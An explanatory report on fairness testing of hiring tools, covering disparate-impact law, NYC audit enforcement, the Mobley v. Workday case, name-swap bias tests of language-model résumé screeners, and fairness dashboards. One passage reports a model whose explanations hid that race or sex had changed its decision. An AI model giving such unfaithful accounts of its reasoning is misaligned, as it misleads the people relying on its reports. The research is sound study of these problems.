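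The criticism applies to AI Fairness 360, which names its ratio after the legal doctrine, and to Aequitas, whose example tolerance applies the same 0.8 to error rates. It applies less to Fairlearn, whose developers avoid legal terms. The ratio is still useful as a quick first check, which is how the agencies used it. Stopping at the ratio is a mistake, especially after a pass, because a toolkit will not prompt users to check whether the hiring tool is valid or whether a better one exists.

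### Why employers can't use group-specific thresholds

A US employer would very likely break the law if it responded to a low ratio by using group-specific thresholds in hiring, one of the mitigation methods that Fairlearn offers. Title VII forbids employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoff scores or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

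Congress added this ban in the same 1991 law that codified disparate impact. During the 1980s, government employment offices had converted aptitude test scores into percentiles within each racial group, a practice known as race-norming. A Black applicant and a white applicant at the 70th percentile of their own groups got the same reported score, even if one had answered more questions correctly. Race-norming produced nearly equal selection rates, and the law ended it.

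The ban's wording also appears to cover other methods that change a model's outputs. AI Fairness 360 includes one called reject option classification, which gives people near the decision threshold the favorable result if they are in the disadvantaged group and the unfavorable result if they are not. It is less clear whether the ban covers reweighing, because that method uses race during training but can produce a model that treats applicants with the same features alike.

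Employers can raise a low ratio more safely by lowering the cutoff for everyone, dropping a feature that contributes to the gap without improving predictions, or choosing a different test. The timing of a change also affects the legal risk. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because the top scorers included too few Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair chance. Pymetrics was at this earlier stage when it searched for features that met the four-fifths rule.

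The ban on separate cutoffs applies to employment tests, not to predictions about patients. A hospital can lower its threshold for one group without violating the ban, though it must still comply with other civil rights laws. It mainly needs to determine whether the extra patients benefit from being flagged. An employer with the same software and the same gap may have no legal way to lower the threshold for one group.

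### Missing audits and weak enforcement

Few employers seem to have published the audits that Local Law 144 requires. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 13 notices telling applicants about an automated hiring tool and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer whose recruiters read résumés alongside a ranking may decide that the ranking is just one factor and that no audit is required, and outsiders cannot easily check that decision.

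Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results, since rejected applicants could use a low ratio as evidence in the first step of a lawsuit. Fines for violating Local Law 144 reach only $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Published audits therefore probably show more favorable results than audits of a random sample of hiring tools would.

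The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in an audit released in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's team found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). City officials had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025). Applicants most need an enforcement agency in those cases because they can't see the problem themselves.

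The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Better enforcement could produce more audits without changing what they measure.

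### The law in late 2026

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability (Executive Order 14281). On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations.

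The EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines in November 2026, according to HRCI. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. The National Law Review cautions that the agency's agenda is a statement of intent and does not change existing law.

Rescission would end the official status of the four-fifths rule, but not disparate-impact liability. Title VII still contains the three steps, which neither an executive order nor an agency can repeal, and applicants can sue without the government's help. An employer that stopped testing because the EEOC had lost interest would be taking a risk. But an employer that adjusts its models to equalize racial outcomes may face more scrutiny, because the Justice Department objects to race-conscious decisions.

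New York City's rule contains its own formula, so the law does not depend on the guidelines. But the rule takes its list of groups from the EEOC's EEO-1 report, an annual form on which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by race and sex. In July 2026, the EEOC proposed eliminating the form, according to Reed Smith's *What's new in U.S. employment reporting requirements*. On December 8, it voted to drop the requirement, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The city's rule defines its categories as those that employers must report on this form, so the city may need to write its own list.

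Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 1, 2026, bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defense against discrimination claims, Mills reports. As described, neither law sets a numerical test for fairness.

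The European Union's AI Act classifies software for recruiting and evaluating job applicants as high-risk. Providers of this software will have to examine their data for possible biases, document how the system works and allow for human oversight, but the act sets no minimum impact ratio. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

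### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in San Francisco. Workday sells hiring software to more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's AI hiring tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims proceed, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*.

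On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this step as a low bar. More than 15,000 people have since joined. In July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants cannot bring such claims, so Workday could still win on this point.

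Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the ruling of June 22, 2026, widened the case in some respects and narrowed it in others. Lin allowed claims under California's employment law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Under that law, Workday can be liable for its own conduct on an employer's behalf, even if the employer is not. She also let one plaintiff argue that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as medical leave.

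Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it. For similar reasons, she struck the theory that Workday is liable as an employer for using the tools on its own applicants. None of these decisions addressed whether the software produces a disparity.

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed certification on November 10 and moved to decertify the age collective, which would require its members to sue individually. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

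### The statistics that could decide the case

The four-fifths rule is unlikely to settle the age claims, because the Uniform Guidelines do not cover age discrimination. A New York bias audit would not help either, since it doesn't compare age groups. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it, and the expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

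Workday also argues that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features assessed them. The suit challenges three of these features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday adds that each employer's recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, and that a court would therefore have to judge job by job whether Workday had acted as the employer's agent.

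Long strings of rejections are weak evidence of discrimination by themselves. According to the plaintiffs, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Competitive jobs attract far more applicants per offer. If applicants had a 2% chance at each job, about 13% of those who applied to 100 jobs would get no offers, even without discrimination.

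Workday bases one argument on the plaintiffs' own declarations, which describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This evidence would be stronger if it came from a random sample of applicants. People join a suit like this because employers turned them down, so their accounts would mostly describe rejections whether or not the features made rejection more likely.

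Comparing the two sets of employers could still be useful. Suppose employers without the features advance 12% of applicants under 40 and 10% of older ones, a ratio of 0.83, while employers with the features advance 12% and 8%, a ratio of 0.67. The wider gap would suggest that the features contribute to the disparity. The employers might differ in other ways, so comparing the same employers before and after they switched a feature on would be better. Data on each applicant's score, age, qualifications and outcome would be better still, because they would show whether equally qualified older people scored lower and whether the score affected their chances.

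The plaintiffs may struggle to get such records. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on May 29, 2026, that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were for legal advice, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. Beeler also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. But she ordered Workday to produce its own EEO-1 reports and related compliance documents, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

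Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. This is understandable for a company facing a lawsuit, but it lets a vendor tell customers that it tests for bias while keeping the results from the people its software screens. Workday told customers in a fact sheet that it tests for bias, and Beeler ruled that mentioning the tests was not enough to waive the privilege.

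## Résumé screening with language models

Pymetrics needed at least 50 successful employees to play its games before it could screen for a role. An employer can skip this step with a general-purpose language model by giving it a job posting and a résumé and asking for a score, a ranking or a yes-or-no decision. But the employer then has little of the data that a fairness audit normally uses. Researchers therefore mostly test these systems by changing the name on a résumé and checking whether the result changes.

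### Why standard toolkits fit poorly

AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn and Aequitas are designed for a table of people from one population, with each person's group, prediction and usually a label. A company that screens résumés with a language model rarely has such a table. Most résumés don't state the applicant's race. The same model may assess accountants and forklift drivers, with different cutoffs. Nobody has recorded which applicants would have done the job well, so the company can't use any metric that needs a label.

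The company can still ask applicants for their race and sex and compare selection rates, as New York City requires. But a low impact ratio would not show whether the model reacted to race or to differences in experience.

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) add a statistical reason in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. In a name test, each résumé appears in two or more versions. The three toolkits have no built-in way to link these versions, so they treat each version as a different person, and the test loses much of its power to detect a difference.

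### A test that changes only the name

Testing résumé screeners by changing the applicant's name is a method from labor economics. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks from employers in Boston and Chicago than those with Black-sounding names. Software allows a more controlled comparison, because a tester can submit the same résumé under both names without a recruiter noticing. The method tests only a limited form of counterfactual fairness, because it changes one sign of group membership but not everything else that membership may have influenced, such as schooling.

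Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 résumés twice each, once with a white-sounding name and once with a Black-sounding one:

| | Black name advanced | Black name rejected |
|---|---|---|
| White name advanced | 400 | 60 |
| White name rejected | 30 | 510 |

The model advances 46% of the résumés under white names and 43% under Black names. For 910 résumés, the name made no difference. If race had no effect, the other 90 should split about evenly, and McNemar's test checks whether they do:

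χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the white name advanced, and c is the number in which only the Black name did. The result is 29² ÷ 90, or 9.3. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An auditor who treated the results as if they came from 2,000 separate people and used the z-test from the pymetrics case would get 1.35, below the required 1.96, and would miss the bias. The impact ratio of 0.93 would not reveal it either.

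McNemar's test detects only an imbalance in which group gains. If the 90 pairs had split 45 to 45, the test would have shown no difference between the groups, even though the outcome for 90 résumés depended on the name. An audit should therefore report how many pairs changed as well as which group gained.

### The 2024 rankings and their re-analysis

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. The models ranked résumés by how well they matched real job descriptions in nine occupations. The résumés were based on real ones, with 80 names added to suggest Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This produced 39,814 combinations, each pairing a job with a set of 80 equally qualified candidates.

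White names ranked significantly higher in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of cases. Résumé length and name frequency also affected the rankings.

The 85.1% is the share of tests with a statistically significant difference, not the size of the bias. With this much data, even a slight preference can be significant. In the top tenth of one model's rankings for accountants and auditors, white names had an advantage of about 10%.

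Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reworked the results to show how large the harm might be and how often it might occur. They focused on one model, GritLM, and calculated the impact ratio between Black and white men among the top 50 candidates in each hiring scenario. Both of the original researchers took part, so this is not an independent check.

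| Way of reporting | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests in which white names ranked significantly higher (2024) | 85.1% |
| Average impact ratio, GritLM, men only | 0.76 |
| Scenarios with a ratio below 0.8 | 55.4% |
| Scenarios with a ratio below 0.67 | 20.7% |

The last two rows describe the same rankings. The 0.8 threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, and 0.67 corresponds to a shortlist of 20 men from one group and 30 from the other. The researchers calculate that this is the smallest significant difference. They conclude that the chance of harm is between about 20% and 57%, and rate the overall risk "very high", partly because so much is uncertain.

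Chance explains some of these low ratios. The calculation divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, whichever group that favors, so any imbalance pushes the ratio below 1. If a screener drew 50 people at random from a very large pool, half Black and half white, the ratio would be below 0.8 about 48% of the time. If it drew them from a pool of only 100, the figure would be 32%. We therefore can't attribute the 55.4% to the model without comparing it with random selection. The 2024 tests are better evidence that the models favored white names, because they recorded the direction of each difference.

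Wilson, Kang and colleagues looked at 28 earlier evaluations of hiring tools and found that 21 included no margin of error for their results.

### Chat models from 2023 to 2026

More recent tests of chat models have mostly found small gaps in the opposite direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, with four pairs of fictitious candidates for each posting. The candidates in a pair differed only in name, and the model answered yes or no to a phone screen. The table shows the oldest model, the two with the largest gaps and all four released in 2026. Gaps are in percentage points, and the share of pairs that changed comes from the race test.

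| Model | Released | Advanced | White minus Black | Pairs that changed | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 7.4% | +0.11 |
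| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo favored white names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored Black names, though two of those results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias first reversed it and then, in OpenAI's models, removed it. That is plausible, but they included only one model from 2023 and did not test the effect of training.

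GPT-5.4-mini has almost no net racial gap, yet changing the name on a résumé altered more of its decisions than it did for GPT-3.5-turbo. Its decisions may be sensitive to small changes in wording rather than to race. An auditor could test this by swapping one white-sounding name for another and counting how many decisions change.

Most of these gaps are too small to violate the four-fifths rule. Even Llama's three-point gap gives an impact ratio of about 0.93. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women, which gives men a ratio of about 0.79, partly because the model advanced so few candidates. A three-point gap has little effect on the ratio if a screener advances half of all applicants, but if it advances 6% of one group and 3% of another, the ratio is 0.5. Many employers are much more selective than the models in this test.

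These results may not hold for the best models of late 2026. The newest model in the test dates from April, the closed commercial models are all smaller, cheaper versions, and the researchers switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini. The results also don't apply to the embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested, which rank candidates by similarity. Those models favored white names in the same year that most of the chat models here had begun to favor Black names. An employer would therefore need to know whether its vendor uses a chat model or an embedding model.

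### Bias that appears in realistic prompts

A model that passes a name test can become biased when the prompt looks more like one an employer would write. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple prompts that told the model not to discriminate, and the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was close to zero. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

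When the prompt included details from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. For Mistral Small, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before they answered removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. The gaps always favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

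The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed. Its explanations never mentioned either and instead contained ordinary comments on the candidate's experience.

Removing names would not solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks added membership in a college alumni network to anonymous résumés. The college was either historically Black, such as Howard, or mostly white, such as Georgetown. The open models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges.

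Their remedy changes the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers. The researchers compared these numbers for white and Black candidates in made-up scenarios to find the direction in which they differed most consistently on average. While the model reads a résumé, the method moves every word to the midpoint along that direction:

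v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v is the list of numbers for a word, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u is the word's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If white candidates average 3 along this direction and Black candidates average 1, the edit sets every position to 2, and the model can no longer use the direction to tell the groups apart. They make the same edit for sex.

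The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when college affiliations signaled race, although the researchers had derived the direction from other signs of race. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores fell by no more than half a point for two of the models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma 3. The main practical obstacle is that an employer that rents a closed model cannot edit its internals and would have to persuade the vendor to do it. Until the vendor does, the employer should at least test the exact prompt it plans to use, and test it again after any change.

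### Whether the screener can judge résumés

A screener that ignores résumés and advances 20% of applicants at random can pass a fairness audit. Over a large number of applicants, it satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds, because it advances 20% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones in every group. McNemar's test on paired résumés would usually find no bias. The only warning sign would be that the two résumés in a pair received different decisions 32% of the time, because each decision is an independent draw.

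Webster (2026), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested for such failures in 13 versions of the models behind eight AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as free users could access them in mid-2025. He wrote résumés for jobs in finance, human resources and fraud prevention, and asked each model to rate them from 1 to 100 for the right job and for the other two. For the human resources job, the standard versions of ChatGPT and Grok gave these ratings:

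| Résumé | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 83 | 92 |
| Fraud prevention | 61 | 92 |
| Finance | 24 | 89 |

In a separate name test, Grok's average rating for the finance and human resources résumés was the same for every race and sex. On its own, this result would make Grok look very fair.

Webster then submitted two résumés from service workers for a finance director's job. One was well written but had nothing to do with finance. The other was sprinkled with financial terms, such as a mention of overheard conversations about working capital, but showed no relevant skill. Grok rated the first 15 and the second 92. Mistral's Magistral, on its LeChat platform, rated them 10 and 89.5. ChatGPT and the faster version of Gemini rated both résumés low.

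Grok was therefore not choosing at random. It could tell a waiter's résumé from a finance director's unless the waiter's used the right words. Calling Grok "incompetent" is a little too strong, but no employer should want to use it for screening. The test used only a handful of résumés, and most of these models have since been replaced. The method is still useful because an employer can repeat it in an afternoon without data on job performance, and should do so before paying for a bias audit.

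### Tools that automate the audit

Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, use language models to write the test résumés as well. Their tool creates candidates with no sign of identity, some suited to the job and some not. It then writes nine versions of each one that combine signs of sex, origin, age, disability, languages spoken and distance from work. In their example, an embedding model ranked 100 candidates for each of five jobs, and the tool calculated nine metrics for the original and each version. Of the 90 results, 86 passed, four were marked for investigation and none failed.

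Some tests passed despite sizable changes in the rankings. The average score barely changed in any version, but candidates moved by four or five places on average. In two versions, 3.2% of candidates entered or left the top ten, below the tool's limit of 5%. Since only a tenth of candidates can be in the top ten, 16% of those on the original shortlists lost their places.

A more serious flaw is that the design ranks each version of a résumé only against the same version of the other candidates' résumés, so older women with disabilities, for example, compete only with one another. If the model took the same number of points from all of them, their ranks would not change. McNemar's test can never find an imbalance here, because every shortlist has ten places and the number of candidates entering always equals the number leaving. A better design would rank each altered résumé against the other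 candidates' unaltered résumés, as would happen in a real applicant pool.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) presents a tool that finds individual decisions a human should review. It replaces a person's race, sex and age group with those of the favored groups, runs the model again and flags the decision if the outcome changes. Barach tested it on simple models trained on census and COMPAS data, not on résumés or language models. In the census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes found 55% of the people whom the model had rejected because of these attributes. Selecting people for review by group found 6%. The comparison favors the tool because its own re-scoring determines who counts as wrongly rejected, but ranking cases this way is a sensible use of reviewers' time.

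### What changing a name leaves out

Names suggest class as well as race. Webster cites research by Gaddis showing that people see a name as less distinctly Black if it is common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. A test that compares an upper-class white name with a working-class Black one may therefore partly measure a preference based on class. Using many names helps only if the names for each race vary in class, so that the auditor can compare names of similar class. The college test has the same difficulty, because a college also suggests prestige and region. The distinction between race and class may not matter much to a rejected applicant, who lost the interview because of the name either way, but a developer needs it to find the cause.

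The test also keeps everything else on the résumé the same, so it misses disparities that come from differences between real résumés. Suppose a model marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment. If more women than men have taken time off to raise children, the model will reject more women. But a paired test gives the man's version the same gap, so it finds no difference. The auditor could test for the penalty directly by submitting résumés with and without the gap. Deciding whether the penalty is justified would still require evidence on how people with such gaps perform.

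A model can have a paired difference of zero and still have a low impact ratio. Suppose a model ignores names and advances all and only the applicants who hold a certain certificate, which 60% of white applicants and 36% of Black applicants have. Changing the name on a résumé never changes the result, but the impact ratio is 0.60 (36% divided by 60%).

In the census data, Barach's model had an impact ratio of 0.078 for women and 0.386 for people who were not white. After he changed every flagged decision to the outcome the person would have had with the favored attributes, the ratios rose only to 0.449 and 0.582. Differences in education, working hours and type of employment accounted for the remaining gap.

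Even this improvement came mostly from leveling down. Of all decisions, 8.0% were flagged, but only 0.9% were rejections that became acceptances. The other 7.1% must have been acceptances that became rejections, which would cut the share of people who advanced from 12.8% to about 6.6%.

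## How people choose and read fairness metrics

An impact ratio can rise because a model accepts more people from one group or because it rejects more from another, and readers of the audit have to work out which. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well HR employees and job seekers read such figures on a dashboard called FairAware. Most could identify the group with the worst results, but the median score on a test of what the figures meant was 43%.

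### The FairAware dashboard

FairAware is a dashboard for auditing software that suggests vacancies to job seekers. That software doesn't reject anyone, so the harm is that some people hear about fewer suitable jobs. Verheyden and colleagues designed FairAware with an HR company and gave some of the metrics everyday names.

| Name on the dashboard | Usual name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Group balance | Statistical parity difference | The group's suggestion rate minus the average rate |
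| Impact ratio | Impact ratio | The group's suggestion rate divided by that of the most favored group |
| Consistency | Consistency | How often similar candidates got the same recommendation |
| What-if fairness | Counterfactual fairness | The share of the group whose recommendation would change if, for example, their sex were different |

None of these metrics needs labels showing who would do a job well, so the dashboard works without them, but it can't show error rates. It also rescales the four values and takes their weighted sum as an "overall fairness score", where higher is better. Users set the weights with sliders or choose a preset. The home page first shows the three groups with the lowest overall scores.

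Verheyden and colleagues used artificial data on 10,000 candidates and 34 vacancies, and added disparities that HR employees had described in interviews. Women had two fewer skills than men on average and were more likely to have a gap in employment. Candidates aged 54 or over also had two fewer skills, and people who didn't speak the local language were slightly less likely to have higher education. A candidate's match score was the share of a vacancy's required skills that the candidate had.

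Because the researchers planted the disparities, they knew the right answers. But one of the four metrics, what-if fairness, could easily miss these disparities. If it changes only a woman's recorded sex, her skills and match score stay the same, so the metric would find no bias. Résumé tests that change only a name miss this kind of bias for the same reason.

### Finding the worst-off group without understanding the metrics

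Verheyden and colleagues recruited 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers online. Each participant took the same comprehension test before and after using the dashboard for about 17 minutes. Their three tasks were to choose an attribute and name the group that faced the most bias, set the weights, and look for a cause of the bias.

Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, usually naming an attribute such as gender instead of a group such as women. Four clearly named the wrong group. The task was fairly easy because the dashboard displays each group's scores and colors the bad ones. Younger people and those who spent longer on the task did better. A high score on the test of understanding did not predict success.

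The median test score rose from 39.6% before the tasks to 43.2% afterward, a small but statistically significant gain. These scores mostly measure how well people understood this particular dashboard, since 72% of the points concerned the overall fairness score and only 16% were for defining metrics.

After using the dashboard, 43 of 70 people correctly chose the meaning of an impact ratio of 0.75 from a list. When they then had to explain the ratio in their own words, with the list still in view, 16 of those 43 got no credit. The scoring may partly explain this, because eight of the 27 people who had not chosen the right answer got full credit for their explanations. The results still matter because New York City requires employers to publish this ratio, presumably for people much like these to read.

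Even specialists can confuse which values of a metric indicate unfairness. Verheyden and colleagues write that some people might take a high impact ratio as a sign of fairness "when it actually indicates the opposite", but on their own dashboard a low ratio is the warning sign.

Participants also rated how well they understood the tool. The table shows how strongly this rating and the test score each correlated with other answers, on a scale from −1 to 1.

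| | Correlation with feeling informed | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with fairness metrics | 0.51 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Familiarity with graphs | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Familiarity with statistics | 0.30 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Finding the tasks demanding | −0.43 | −0.17 (not significant) |

People who already knew about fairness metrics felt much better informed than others but scored only slightly better on the test, if at all. The correlation between feeling informed and the test score was 0.26, and HR employees did no better than job seekers. An employer therefore can't confirm that its staff understand an audit by asking them whether they do. The participants were paid volunteers judging invented data, so people with a real decision to make might take more care.

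People's opinions of the dashboard's features also didn't reliably show how they used them. Seven people said that a graph of how the attributes influence one another had helped them most, but only two of them used it when looking for the cause of a bias, the task it was designed for.

Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short quizzes into such tools, with questions such as whether the overall score would rise or fall if a group's balance got worse. They have not yet tested whether quizzes help.

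### What a single fairness score conceals

During the design interviews, two of five people misunderstood the overall fairness score. One asked whether 77% meant that the software treated 77 out of 100 people fairly. In fact the score isn't a share of anything, and its value depends on the weights. Suppose the dashboard gives two groups these results, with each metric rescaled so that 100 is best:

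| | Women | Candidates aged 54 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Group balance | 60 | 80 |
| Impact ratio | 60 | 80 |
| Consistency | 90 | 60 |
| What-if fairness | 90 | 60 |
| Overall score, equal weights | 75 | 70 |
| Overall score, weights of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% | 66 | 76 |

With equal weights, older candidates appear to be worse off. A user who cares mainly about suggestion rates and chooses the second set of weights will conclude that women are worse off, even though the software has treated each candidate the same way in both cases. The weights also affect which groups a user sees first, because the home page highlights those with the lowest overall scores.

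Equal weights still favor the group's suggestion rate, which makes up half of the overall score because group balance and the impact ratio both come from it.

Rescaling matters as much as the weights. In the example, an impact ratio of 0.6 becomes 60 and a ratio of 0.8 becomes 80. If the designer instead scored a ratio of 0.5 as zero, these values would become 20 and 60. With equal weights, both groups would then have an overall score of 65, and women would lose their five-point lead even though the weights had not changed.

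In an overall score, a good result on one metric can also offset a bad result on another. Women's impact ratio of 0.6 is far below four-fifths, yet their overall score with equal weights is a respectable 75. Suppose the developer tries to raise the ratio by adding points to every woman's match score. Women's group balance and impact ratio improve, but what-if fairness gets worse, because a man with the same skills may now get a different recommendation. If these changes cancel out, the overall score stays at 75, even though the developer has made a controversial choice that an employer might not be allowed to make.

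FairAware shows the four separate values beside the overall score, so an attentive user can see such changes. An organization that needs a single verdict could set a minimum for each metric instead of adding them up. With a minimum impact ratio of 0.8, the result for women in the example would fail whatever the weights.

### What practitioners did with Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360

Data scientists have also had trouble with these choices. The main studies of how they use toolkits date from 2021 to 2023, and the software and its documentation have changed since then.

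Lee and Singh (2021) compared open-source toolkits with what industry practitioners needed. According to Thirunahari's summary of *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, they found that the toolkits were hard to learn and gave little guidance on which metric to use. Some toolkits overloaded users with information, while others simplified too much. FairAware's designers faced the same dilemma when they put an overall score above four separate metrics.

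Deng and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to think aloud while working with Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 (*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, 2022). Participants copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one reasoned about which metric suited the problem. Some dropped sensitive features such as race from the data.

People who learn a toolkit by copying its example code also copy choices made for the example. A hospital analyst who adapted AI Fairness 360's medical expenditure tutorial would also adopt its label, which counts visits and nights in the hospital, and its target ratio of 0.8. The code would run without errors even if neither the label nor the ratio suited the hospital's program.

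Dropping race from a model's inputs can be reasonable, but it doesn't make the model fair. The care-management algorithm did not use race and still underestimated the needs of Black patients. If the analyst also deletes race from the dataset, the toolkit can't compare racial groups. The usual solution is to keep race out of the model and store it separately for the audit.

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, looked at whether toolkits make developers think about harm more broadly. They asked 30 practitioners to develop a model and found that toolkits could improve their work or make it worse, depending partly on the person and the organization. Both effects are plausible, since a list of metrics can remind a developer to check error rates as well as selection rates, but a full set of passing results can also lead the developer to believe that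 nothing else, including the label, needs checking.

A later study led by Balayn, *Harmful Impacts of ML*, found no standard set of concerns or practices among developers. Two competent teams could therefore audit the same model in different ways and reach different conclusions, even with the same toolkit.

### Automated modeling tools in HR

Some HR departments have no data scientist to make these choices. They can use automated machine learning (AutoML) software, which takes a table of records and selects and tunes a model. *Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025), a doctoral thesis in business administration, compared eight such tools. Four of them, including DataRobot and Dataiku, have graphical interfaces, and the other four, including AutoGluon and PyCaret, are code libraries.

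Very few of the tools displayed metrics such as statistical parity difference or equalized odds for each group. Users of the code libraries often had to write their own checks or install another library. Most of the tools gave users little control over fairness settings, and those that reported a fairness metric rarely explained what had caused a gap.

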